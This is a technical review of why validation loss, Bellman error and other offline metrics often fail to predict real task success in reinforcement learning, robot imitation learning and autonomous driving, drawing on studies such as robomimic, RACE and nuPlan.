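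*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the Bellman error can be small while the value estimates are badly wrong. The Bellman error at a state equals the value error there minus γ times the expected value error at the next state, so errors in the same direction partly cancel. With γ = 0.99, a value function that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 1. A value function that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low at each state has a Bellman error of the same average size.

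Missing data make this worse. Suppose the team wants to evaluate a policy that turns round at blocked doorways, but the recordings show the robot reaching one and never turning round. The network can then assign any value to turning round and still have zero Bellman error on the recordings, provided its values for the preceding steps are consistent with that value.

Fujimoto and colleagues found both effects in five simulated locomotion tasks. They compared a method that minimises Bellman error directly with fitted Q-evaluation, which repeatedly trains the network towards targets computed from an older copy of itself. On the humanoid task, with the noisiest recordings, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07 and a value error of 63% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 484 but a value error of only 10%. Its value error was also lower on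 every other dataset collected by a noisy policy.

Bellman error did correlate strongly with value error when Fujimoto and colleagues looked at one algorithm at a time, with data from the policy under evaluation. Within a single run of that kind, a falling Bellman error may therefore indicate that value error is falling too, though Bellman error can't be used to rank value functions from different methods.

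Their tasks contained no randomness, and randomness adds a further problem. A team normally calculates the squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation from single recorded transitions. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026) point out in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* that this adds a variance term that depends on the value function. If the next doorway is blocked at random, a value function that correctly rates a blocked doorway lower than a clear one has a larger variance term than one that rates them the same.

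### Policy gradients: a loss built for its gradient

Policy-gradient methods minimise a quantity that OpenAI's example code calculates as

loss = −(1/N) Σ w_t log π(a_t | s_t)

The sum runs over the N steps that the current policy has just taken, and w_t is the return of the episode containing step t. The gradient is correct for one update on these data, but a small example shows why the value of the loss does not indicate how well the policy performs.

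Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. If it fails every trip, every weight in the loss is zero, so the loss is zero too. If it delivers every parcel but picks at random between two equally good actions at each step, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The robot that never delivers anything therefore has the lower loss. If failures earned −1 instead, the optimiser could lower the loss without limit by making the actions from failed trips ever less likely, regardless of what the robot did in their place.

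The blog post *rl qa* (2021) objects that the expression is still a loss in the sense that it supervises the training of a network once fresh data have been collected. This is compatible with OpenAI's warning, which is against treating the value as a measure of progress.

### World models: objective mismatch

Validation loss measures how well a world model predicts, but the model's purpose is to help an agent choose actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the conflict between these two aims. A typical system trains its model to make the recorded next states as likely as possible, without taking reward into account, and then picks actions that maximise reward according to that model.

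In a test on cartpole, where a cart must balance a pole, reward peaked at a very different epoch from the lowest validation loss. The better-performing models eventually began to lose reward, but validation loss was still improving slowly after 500 epochs, so a patience rule would have let training run well past the best model.

Another experiment started with a model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making its predictions less accurate on validation data. The reward fell to 98, while the validation score improved slightly. Because this was a deliberate attack, it shows that such models exist but doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them.

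*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes how a mismatch between a model's accuracy and the agent's return can arise in both directions. An agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong, because the model overestimates the reward there. Or it may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate model. The first case resembles a rare scenario that the agent's own choices make common. For example, a delivery robot whose model wrongly predicts that boxes slide aside would plan its routes through them.

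*Search or Scoring?* (2026) studied planners that use a visual world model to choose among candidate action sequences. About half of the squared error in predicted cost was common to all the candidates for a task, so it had no effect on the choice. The rest affected the ranking of candidates considerably. Across 336 combinations of task and model, the median rank correlation between the predicted and real costs of 30 candidates was 0.53, and it was below 0.3 in 29% of combinations.

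For language-model agents, *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) compared training on the correct next observation with training on a mismatched one. Training on mismatched observations lowered prediction accuracy by 15% to 62%, but success on a single attempt differed by less than three percentage points. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), one model predicted touch signals better than another by a standard similarity score (0.456 against 0.278). The model with the higher score failed every attempt to insert an HDMI plug, while the other succeeded in 70% of attempts. The score was still somewhat informative, since a third model with the best predictions of all succeeded every time.

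Researchers have tried to align lower loss with higher return. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data near the best trajectory, which helped when data were scarce but requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Eysenbach and colleagues trained the model and policy on a single objective, a lower bound on expected return. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys many such remedies and still calls the problem a substantial research gap.

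### Off-policy evaluation: estimating return from logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates the quantity of interest, which is the return a new policy would collect. It uses data recorded while a different policy, called the logging policy, was running.

One family of methods, importance sampling, multiplies each recorded episode's return by the product, over all steps, of π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t), where π is the new policy and π_b the logging policy. The estimate is right on average if the logging policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might. Suppose, though, that the logging policy chose evenly between two actions and the new policy always takes the same one. After ten steps, one recorded episode in 1,024 matches the new policy, and after 20 steps about one in a million. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the exponential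 growth of variance with episode length as the method's critical weakness.

Having little data on a rare scenario makes importance sampling unreliable even when the policies differ in only one decision. Suppose the team has logs of 10,000 trips, ten of them with a blocked doorway, and the old policy had a 5% chance of turning round at each blocked doorway. The new policy always turns round. There is a 60% chance that the logs contain no example of this, in which case the new policy's estimated success rate at blocked doorways is zero. If the old policy turned round once and delivered the parcel, that trip gets a weight of 20, and the estimate is 200%. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the total weight, would give an estimate of 100% based on that one trip. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that, in general, variance is proportional to the square of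 the new policy's probability of an action, divided by the logging policy's probability.

Other methods, such as fitted Q-evaluation or running the policy inside a learned world model, fill the gaps by generalising. They avoid the exponential variance, but their own settings need tuning. Liu and colleagues ask how to choose those settings, and describe validation in offline reinforcement learning as an open problem. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, tests each candidate value function for violations of the Bellman equation, using the other candidates to choose where to test, and selects the candidate whose largest violation is smallest.

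Van der Laan and colleagues show that the version used in Liu and colleagues' experiments can perform poorly when candidates differ mainly in rare states that the validation sample missed. They also propose a related method that is competitive with it on two benchmarks and often more accurate on one of them. But this method also averages over held-out transitions, so a blocked doorway that doesn't appear in them cannot affect its choice.

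How well off-policy evaluation selects policies depends on the estimator and the candidates. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested one-step decisions, which avoid the problem of long episodes. With three candidate policies, predicting outcomes with a model identified the best one more often than importance weighting did, by 6 to 11 percentage points. With seven candidates, the advantage shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and importance weighting lost slightly less value through wrong choices. In *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026), weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation ranked the same two of four policies highest, but in opposite order. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimators side by side because each has different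 weaknesses.

Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) note in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* that recordings of robots handling objects usually end at a time limit, so a robot that was about to succeed looks the same as one that was stuck. Their method credits a timed-out episode if it passed through states resembling those in a successful one. A timed-out episode without such states still counts as a failure, which seems most likely to happen in a scenario with few recordings.

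The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that the estimates improve when the new policy resembles the logging policy. It concludes that the estimates can help choose a policy but cannot validate behaviour absent from the logs. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run often resemble each other, and Echevarrieta and colleagues suggest using data from a run's earlier policies to help choose among later ones.

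Learned simulators are improving quickly. *ProWorld* (2026) runs robot policies inside a video world model. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, its simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other models. It still overestimates weak policies. According to its fitted line, a policy that always fails in reality would succeed about 11% of the time in simulation.

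A team can choose a bad policy even when an evaluator's scores correlate very highly with real success rates. Suppose four policies have real success rates of 100%, 65%, 0% and 0%, and an evaluator scores the first two equally and the others at zero. The correlation is 0.96, but the team may pick the policy that fails 35% of the time. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) calculates this worst case for published robot evaluators. For one evaluator with a correlation of 0.958 across four policies, the chosen policy's success rate could be about 35 percentage points below the best.

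## Robot experiments: validation loss compared with task success

Loss and return can diverge in theory, but the theory doesn't predict how large the gap will be in robotics. Measuring the gap requires running many checkpoints in closed loop, which is slow on a real robot, so researchers made the first large comparisons in simulation.

### Early comparisons in simulation

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, often called robomimic after its software, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robot arms to copy human demonstrations. They ran 50 rollouts of every saved checkpoint to compare the one with the lowest validation loss, the last one and the one with the highest success rate. The table gives success rates in per cent for two tasks, averaged over three training runs. In Square, an arm places a square nut on a rod. In Transport,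 two arms move a hammer from a closed container to a bin. Some policies receive camera images and others receive exact object positions. Some also have a memory of recent observations.

| Task and input | Memory | Lowest validation loss | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, positions | No | 20.0 | 65.3 | 78.7 |
| Square, positions | Yes | 7.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Square, images | No | 20.6 | 44.7 | 62.0 |
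| Square, images | Yes | 35.3 | 64.7 | 82.0 |
| Transport, positions | No | 0.0 | 11.3 | 17.3 |
| Transport, positions | Yes | 4.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |
| Transport, images | No | 16.0 | 38.7 | 55.3 |
| Transport, images | Yes | 0.0 | 58.7 | 72.0 |

Relative to the best checkpoint, choosing by validation loss reduced the success rate by 57% to 100%, and keeping the last checkpoint reduced it by 12% to 35%. The paper's text gives a single range of 10% to 100% for both rules, while a Stanford AI Lab summary gives 50% to 100% for the lowest-loss checkpoint. Mandlekar and colleagues measured the summary's figure in simulation, though Cowling repeats it as a result on the robot.

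Some of the gap between the last checkpoint and the best one is probably due to chance, because the best checkpoint is the one with the highest of 30 or 40 noisy success rates. A success rate of 75% measured over 50 rollouts has a standard error of about six points, which is too small for chance to explain a fall from 84% to 7%.

Validation loss reached its minimum between epochs 100 and 300, in runs of 600 or 2,000 epochs. Task success often kept rising long after that, even while the loss increased substantially. More validation data didn't help. With 30% of the Square data held out instead of 10%, the lowest-loss checkpoint succeeded in 2.7% of rollouts and the best checkpoint in 80.7%, so a noisy loss estimate was not the main problem.

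Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated locomotion and hand-manipulation tasks. They found that comparing visited states selects better settings than comparing actions. For some combinations of algorithm and task, though, the settings selected by action error still earned at least 75% of the demonstrator's score. Calculating this error on held-out demonstrations instead of the training ones made little difference, and the researchers suggest that it might be better to train on all the demonstrations. Comparing visited states requires rollouts but no reward function.

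Return can also vary a great deal between checkpoints that have almost the same loss. In behaviour cloning, each update uses a small random batch of demonstrations, so the weights move in a partly random direction. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found that this randomness hardly changed the cloning loss in continuous-control tasks but made return over long episodes swing sharply. They trace the swings to unstable feedback between policy and environment, which magnifies small differences in action as the episode goes on. Many standard remedies failed, but an exponential moving average (EMA), which replaces the latest weights with a running average of the weights from recent updates, worked surprisingly well. Without EMA, the loss gives little basis for choosing between neighbouring checkpoints, even if one achieves a much higher return.

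### Cowling's comparison on a real arm

In October 2026, Cowling compared validation loss with task success on a physical robot. The robot, a small arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars, had 30 seconds to pick up a green ball lying near two red ones and drop it in a basket. The study reused 82 of the checkpoints and 930 of the rollouts from an earlier paper, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), and measured the checkpoints' validation loss on 25 demonstrations that no model had trained on.

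The study covers four kinds of policy. ACT and Diffusion Policy both learn from scratch. ACT predicts the next 100 actions at once, while Diffusion Policy starts with a random sequence of actions and gradually removes the noise. SmolVLA and the larger π0.5 are vision-language-action models, which developers pretrain on recordings from other robots and then adapt to the task. Cowling trained each policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations. Diffusion Policy appears twice because Cowling also trained it on a trimmed copy of the recordings.

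The four training losses are on different scales, so Cowling also calculated an action error. This is the average absolute difference between the actions a policy would send to the arm and the demonstrator's actions, over the steps the arm would carry out before the policy makes a new prediction. The table shows the correlation between this error and success within each model line. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower error always went with higher success.

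| Model line | Checkpoints | Correlation with success | Expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Correlation among checkpoints with equal training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 20 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | 15 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | 20 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 10 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 10 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

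Lower error went with higher success, but mainly because both improve with more demonstrations. ACT, for example, succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts with 12 demonstrations and 37 of 40 with 100. Among checkpoints with equal training data, error had no detectable relation to success. Noise could hide a modest relation, since most checkpoints had only ten rollouts. In the scaling study, Cowling found that two tests of the same checkpoint differed by two successes in ten on average.

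At 200 demonstrations, the model lines with lower error generally did worse on the robot, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and success. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts across all amounts of data.

With five model lines, a correlation this high would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison also favours policies that predict fewer steps ahead, because errors grow with distance into the future. Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps and Diffusion Policy over 24. Comparing SmolVLA with π0.5 is fairer because both predict 50 steps ahead. Their errors at 200 demonstrations were almost equal, 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%. The error did not distinguish the good policy from the mediocre one in this pair, but this is a weaker finding than if the better policy had a clearly higher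 error.

### The arm that never starts

Most of the difference between SmolVLA and π0.5 comes from initiation failure, in which the arm never leaves its rest pose. SmolVLA failed this way 47% of the time and untrimmed Diffusion Policy 96% of the time, while ACT and π0.5 never did.

Held-out demonstrations contain no cases of a policy failing to start moving, and a policy prone to this failure can even score better on them. Each recording begins with a stretch, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moves. The correct action on those frames is to hold still, so a policy that never starts scores well on them. Cowling compares the result to a known problem with driving policies that fail to restart after stopping.

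With the idle stretch trimmed from the recordings, Diffusion Policy went from 2 successes in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70 for the same combinations of dataset and training seed, while its scores on held-out data became slightly worse. Those scores come from different frames, so they aren't strictly comparable, but nothing in either set indicated so large an improvement. The problem isn't unique to this arm, since Cowling cites earlier work in which OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, froze during testing until its developers filtered near-zero actions out of the training data.

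How often policies started moving the arm also varied between training runs that looked the same offline. Four SmolVLA policies, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds, started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their 10 rollouts, although their action errors differed by only about 1%. Two Diffusion Policy models trained on the untrimmed recordings with EMA moved the arm in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for a matching pair without EMA, although the validation numbers were almost the same. This difference would fit Block and colleagues' findings, but Cowling trained the models separately and tested them on different days, so EMA may not be the cause.

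Lighting accounts for part of the failure. The test room was dimmer than when the operator recorded the demonstrations. In brighter light, untrimmed Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 rollouts, compared with 2 of 50 for the same checkpoints in dim light. SmolVLA's figure barely changed, at 36 and 32 of 50.

Action error predicted success well once the arm started moving. Across SmolVLA checkpoints, its correlation with success was −0.81 among rollouts in which the arm moved, but its correlation with how often the arm started was only −0.18. SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal action errors at 200 demonstrations, and their success rates among started rollouts were also close, at 71% and 73%. Cowling therefore recommends reporting the start rate separately from the success rate among started rollouts.

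### Loss and action error as stopping signals

Cowling also scored 700 checkpoints from 70 training runs, which shows when early stopping on each measure would have ended training. For Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA, held-out loss was lowest at the first saved checkpoint for every amount of data, then rose to between 2 and 5.3 times that value. Early stopping on this loss would have ended all of those runs at 10% of their schedule. From that point to the end of training, action error stayed roughly level on small datasets and fell on large ones, by up to 29% for Diffusion Policy and 12% for SmolVLA.

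Validation loss and task success diverge because these policies learn by removing noise from corrupted demonstrations. After long training on a fixed set, the network moves any noisy input strongly towards actions it has seen. The right action for a held-out frame is slightly different, so many individual denoising steps move strongly towards the wrong action, and the average loss rises. On the robot, however, the policy runs all the steps in sequence and ends at a familiar action, which suits the situation increasingly well as training continues. ACT has no such sequence, and its loss directly measures error in the actions. Its validation loss and task success both levelled off early and stayed flat.

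Based on this evidence, Cowling considers action error a sound signal for when to stop training. It levelled off within the first 20% to 40% of ACT's training schedule. Stopping on action error also correctly let training continue for Diffusion Policy with 100 or 200 demonstrations, the only cases still improving on held-out data when training ended. Action error is also useful for spotting broken runs, which stand out from the rest.

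Cowling recommends stopping on action error, but also used action error to measure the improvement in these cases and ran only the final checkpoints on the arm. It is therefore unknown whether task success levelled off when the error did. Cowling mentions a community experiment in which ACT's validation loss changed by 2% while its success in simulation rose by more than 15%. *RACE* tested intermediate checkpoints of a similar policy, a diffusion policy, on a real arm and found that validation loss and action error both ranked them in nearly the reverse order of their task success. Those policies had only 20 demonstrations of each task, alongside a large general dataset, so the training data may explain why the two studies differ.

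The rest of Cowling's results also come from one task, one arm and one laboratory. They are strong evidence that validation can miss a failure entirely, but weaker evidence about rare scenarios, because initiation failure was very common in use.

### Critical Interval MSE: scoring only the steps that matter

Some researchers have tried to repair offline error rather than replace it with rollouts. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, start from the observation that most of a demonstration has little bearing on whether the task succeeds. A gripper can carry a bottle along many different paths, but it has to close on the bottle precisely. Their method has five steps:

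1. An AI agent watches the video of each held-out demonstration and marks the critical intervals, such as a grasp, an insertion or a fine alignment. It follows the same written instructions for every task.
2. The software discards all other frames.
3. It combines the policy's predictions as the robot would. One option is to average the actions that several overlapping predictions propose for the same moment.
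4. It compares the result with the demonstrator's actions, allowing small shifts in timing, so that closing the gripper a fraction late doesn't count as an error.
5. It takes the median squared error over the remaining frames.

The researchers tested the method on 27 simulated policies, grouped by what varied between them. The table gives the rank correlation between error and success, so −1 is again ideal. They also use a median to calculate ordinary action error, but they take it over all frames.

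| What varied | Checkpoints | Ordinary action error | Critical Interval MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Amount of data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Fine-tuning method | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the action network | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |
| All policies | 27 | −0.61 | −0.87 |

Of all 27 policies, the one with the lowest ordinary action error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below the best, while choosing by the new score gave the best policy. Restricting the error to critical intervals, without the other adjustments, reduced the gap to 25.8 points. The row for training steps matters most for early stopping, and in that row ordinary error ranked the checkpoints perfectly. The row covers only five widely spaced checkpoints, but it shows that ordinary error can work within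 a training run.

On a real arm, Huang and colleagues compared four policies at a time, on four tasks with either new objects or new surroundings. The new score correlated better with task success than ordinary error did in most of the eight comparisons, but its top-ranked policy was better in only two and no better in the other six. The new score worked worst on tasks where the validation demonstrations came from different operators than the training ones. A policy can look bad on such data just because it has learned another person's style. For unplugging a cable in new surroundings, both scores had a correlation of +0.40.

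Because the score is a median, it is less useful for rare scenarios. If blocked doorways made up 0.1% of a delivery robot's critical frames, even an enormous error on them would hardly change the median, though it would raise a mean.

### RACE: tolerances and a running product

*RACE* keeps all the frames but changes how errors count. It addresses the problem in the earlier example of two delivery robots, where policy A makes one fatal error at a doorway and policy B makes small, harmless errors throughout. The calculation needs a set of recorded successful trips and proceeds as follows:

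1. At each recorded moment, measure the deviation δ between the policy's predicted actions and the recorded ones. Movement and rotation have different units, so each gets its own deviation.
2. Find the recorded moments that look most similar, and measure how much the actions at those moments differ from one another. A chosen quantile of these differences becomes the threshold η. It is tight where successful trips all did the same thing and loose where they varied.
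3. Give the prediction a score of 1 if δ is within the threshold, and otherwise exp(−(δ/η − 1)).
4. Combine the scores for movement and rotation into a single step score p, which depends most on the worse of the two.
5. Multiply the step scores together as the trip proceeds, so that C_t = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t. Average C_t over the trip, and then over all the recorded trips.

Suppose a trip has 100 steps, the doorway comes at step 50, and the threshold is 1 degree at the doorway and wider elsewhere. Policy B, which is 1 degree off at every step, scores 1. Policy A is 5 degrees off at the doorway, so its step score there is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018. Its running product stays at 0.018 for the rest of the trip and averages about 0.50 over all 100 steps. The plain average of policy A's step scores would be 0.99.

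The penalty depends on when the error happens. If the robot reached the doorway at step 95, policy A would score 0.94 but still fail to deliver the parcel.

In simulation, the researchers ranked 12 checkpoints from each training run on eight two-armed tasks, using ten held-out demonstrations per task. They measured each checkpoint's true success rate with 200 rollouts. They reversed the sign of the error measures, so a correlation of +1 is ideal.

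| Measure on held-out demonstrations | Rank correlation with success | Runs in which the best checkpoint ranked first | Runs in which it ranked in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% | 95% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 31% | 75% |
| Action error | −0.22 | 0% | 20% |

The estimated correlation for validation loss is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 0.93 and overlaps RACE's interval of 0.72 to 0.92. RACE's clearer advantage is its consistency when the researchers replaced the demonstrations with successful rollouts from another policy. Its correlation was still 0.79, while the correlation for validation loss fell to −0.10. On this evidence, RACE is good at narrowing 12 checkpoints down to five for testing, but less good at picking the best one.

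Validation loss did better than action error here, whereas Cowling's training curves suggest the opposite for similar policies. Neither measure seems reliably better across tasks and training data.

A further test showed that policies with nearly the same average error can differ greatly in task success. The researchers added noise to a trained policy, either spread evenly over the whole task or concentrated where the robot aligns a lid with a box. They adjusted the amounts so that the mean squared error changed almost equally, by 2.46% and 2.47%. The spread-out noise lowered success by 4 percentage points and the RACE score by 1.4%, while the concentrated noise lowered success by 40 percentage points and the RACE score by 52.7%.

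The researchers also ran 1,800 rollouts on a real arm, with two kinds of policy and three tasks for each. RACE's rankings agreed with task success for both kinds of policy. Validation loss was moderately informative for π0.5, and the researchers suspect that large-scale pretraining kept that model from overfitting. These results used scoring settings chosen separately for each task. In simulation, using one shared set of settings lowered the average correlation from 0.80 to 0.69, so RACE's rankings will probably be less reliable on a new task without tuning.

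### Scenarios missing from the reference set

Neither Critical Interval MSE nor RACE can detect a failure in a scenario missing from the reference recordings, because both score a policy's predictions on recorded observations. *RACE* acknowledges that the metric cannot predict behaviour in unseen states that the policy's own actions produce. Huang and colleagues tested policies under new conditions, and their score ranked the policies better than ordinary error did for new object positions and new skills, though not for new backgrounds. But they had validation demonstrations from those same conditions, so someone had already anticipated each change and recorded it.

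A few recordings of a rare scenario only partly solve the problem. If one of ten reference trips includes a blocked doorway, failing there can lower the RACE score by at most 0.1. The threshold may also be wrong, because most recorded views of that doorway come from trips where the robot drove straight through, and only one comes from a trip where it turned round. If the software treats these views as similar, the actions recorded with them differ greatly, and the threshold could be wide enough to accept driving into the boxes.

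Critical Interval MSE and RACE would probably both fail to detect initiation failure. The opening frames involve no contact with an object, so Critical Interval MSE would most likely discard them, and RACE would give a perfect score for holding still while the demonstrator holds still. Cowling proposes a test that would show each policy the opening frames, with the arm at rest, and check whether the predicted actions would move the arm within a second. The idea came from watching rollouts fail, and nobody has yet reported whether the test works.

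A team can also search the recordings for gaps without running the policy. Cowling used the camera images to map where the ball lay in every demonstration and test. The two hardest test positions, with success rates of 22% and 25%, were also the farthest from any ball in the 12-demonstration training set, at 60 and 38 millimetres. The easiest, with a 45% success rate, was 9 millimetres away. Across all ten positions, the correlation between distance and success was −0.63, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance, and the pattern disappeared in models trained on 200 demonstrations. Distance would be harder to define for a corridor than for a ball on a table, because the team must first decide that boxes are one of the things to look for.

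### A compressed policy that passed its offline tests

A policy can also fail on a familiar task because its own actions lead to states that the recordings don't cover. *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (Jia, 2026) describes such a case. Jia compressed Octo, an open-source robot policy, from 12 layers to 8 by training the smaller network to imitate the larger one. On 600 held-out recordings, the compressed policy had 99.6% of the original's accuracy in predicting the gripper and matched its error in the direction of movement. In simulated rollouts of putting an aubergine in a basket, the original succeeded in 40 of 72 attempts, while the compressed policy never succeeded.

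In 24 rollouts examined more closely, the compressed policy moved the aubergine in 18 and grasped it in 11, while the original policy did each in 20. The largest gap was in delivering it to the basket, which the original did in 15 rollouts and the compressed policy in none. Validation loss averaged over all the steps of many recordings gives little weight to that one stage.

Jia trained the compressed policy for another 5,000 steps on the same data, but success stayed at zero. Adding recordings from the task's own domain also left success at zero, although it brought some of the policy's action statistics closer to the original's. The compressed policy tended to lift too little, but adding a constant upward correction didn't help, and neither did blocking downward arm commands after the gripper closed.

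Training on 324 successful rollouts of the original policy in the simulated environment did work. Jia replaced half of each training batch with these rollouts and changed nothing else. On object layouts that didn't appear in the rollouts, the repaired policy succeeded 18 times in 36, compared with 17 for the original. An otherwise identical run without the rollouts never succeeded more than once. The most likely explanation is that the policy needed examples from the states it reaches in use. However, the new data also contained only successes and had the simulator's visual appearance, and Jia did not test these factors separately.

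The case covers one model family, one task and one simulator, so it doesn't show how often compression has this effect. The effect was also easy to detect, since 24 rollouts were enough to tell the two policies apart. A failure confined to blocked doorways would be much harder to find this way, because 24 ordinary trips would rarely include a blocked doorway.

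## Driving: prediction error, simulated driving and failures on the road

Developers can train a driving policy by behaviour cloning, as they can a robot arm. They have an even stronger reason to evaluate it on recordings, because a bad checkpoint on a public road can injure someone. Three years before the robomimic comparison, researchers were testing how well prediction error indicates driving quality.

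### Steering error and success in simulation

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 models to steer a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The models differed in training data, network depth, loss function and protection against overfitting. The researchers tested each model at 11 points in training, both on recorded driving and on 25 simulated trips. They calculated how strongly steering error correlated with success rate in a new town and new weather, using the half of the results with the lowest error.

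For mean squared error, the usual training loss for such models, the correlation was only 0.39 (ignoring the sign, so 1 is ideal). Better validation data raised it to 0.54 when the recordings included moments where software had nudged the steering off course and the expert driver corrected it, and to 0.77 with images from two side-facing cameras as well as the front one. A side camera shows roughly what the front camera would see if the car were pointing the wrong way, so error on those images partly measures whether the policy can recover.

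Changing the error measure also helped, even with ordinary recordings from one camera. Mean absolute error had a correlation of 0.61, although it gives large mistakes less weight than squared error does. The number of frames in which the policy chose wrongly between left, straight and right had a correlation of 0.65. Thresholded relative error, which counts the frames where the steering is off by more than a set fraction of the correct angle, had a correlation of 0.64. Weighting errors by the car's speed didn't help further.

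The researchers also used these measures to choose among models that differed in one respect, such as the amount of training data. In 12 comparisons of two to four models each, the model with the lowest mean squared error was the best driver six times, and the one with the lowest thresholded relative error was the best ten times. Picking at random would have found the best driver about five times.

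Two of the models had similar average steering errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed could drive straight for a while but then turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. Its predictions looked much like the other model's except for a large error during a turn, which barely affected the average.

Accuracy on turns also distinguished good models from bad ones on real dashboard-camera recordings. Of three networks that predicted whether the driver would accelerate, brake or turn, the best and worst had almost the same accuracy on straight driving, 90.4% and 90.0%, but scored 50.7% and 32.4% on turns. Their overall accuracies were 83.3% and 78.0%, a much smaller gap than on turns.

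Performance on turns can lag behind the average throughout a training run. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), turns made up only 5–6% of the data. Between epoch 10 and the end of training (after epoch 50), validation loss roughly halved, but a score for detecting turns rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. At the end of training, the error was about twice as high on right turns as on straight roads, and about 2.6 times as high on left turns. Shortly after epoch 10, the loss jumped to 37 times its previous level and did not recover until about epoch 20. A patience of five epochs would have ended the run during that spike. Stopping then would have sacrificed little of the turn score, but these offline measures don't show how much the later training improved the driving.

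### Cars that stop and do not restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) used early stopping when they trained cloned policies for harder trips. They checked the error on two hours of held-out driving every 20,000 updates and stopped training when it rose for three checks. For policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of demonstrations, the table shows the percentage of trips that succeeded and the percentage that ran out of time on streets without other traffic.

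| Test condition | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Timeouts, 10 hours | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97 | 96 | 1 | 2 |
| New town and weather | 91 | 55 | 4 | 42 |

Many of these cars had stopped and never started again. In the demonstrations, a car that is stationary in one frame, for instance at a red light, is nearly always stationary in the next. The policy can therefore learn that low speed means no acceleration, without learning what the driver was waiting for. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem, and it closely resembles the failure of the robot arm that never left its rest pose.

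Ten times as much data made the problem worse in the new town because most of the extra driving repeated common behaviour. More data also increased the share of trips that ran out of time with the throttle unused for at least the last eight seconds. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem but did not remove it. The researchers also noticed that the policies reacted better to other vehicles when the model and colour were common in the training data.

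Stopping on validation error did not prevent these failures, but the experiment can't show that it caused them. Every run used the same stopping rule, so there is no comparison with longer training.

### Good forecasts and bad driving on nuPlan

CARLA's towns are artificial, but nuPlan, a later benchmark, starts its simulations from about 1,300 hours of real driving. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planner's eight-second forecast matches the path the human driver took. Its closed-loop score reflects collisions, progress, comfort and obedience to the rules while the planner drives for 15 seconds. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on both. The scores below run from 0 to 100.

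| Planner | Type | Open loop | Closed loop, other cars react | Closed loop, other cars replay recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, with simulation of each option | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed with learned corrections | 84 | 92 | 93 |

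IDM, a car-following rule more than twenty years old, predicted the human driver's path least accurately but drove better than every purely learned planner. In one scenario, it got a low open-loop score because it took a different lane from the human, though it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

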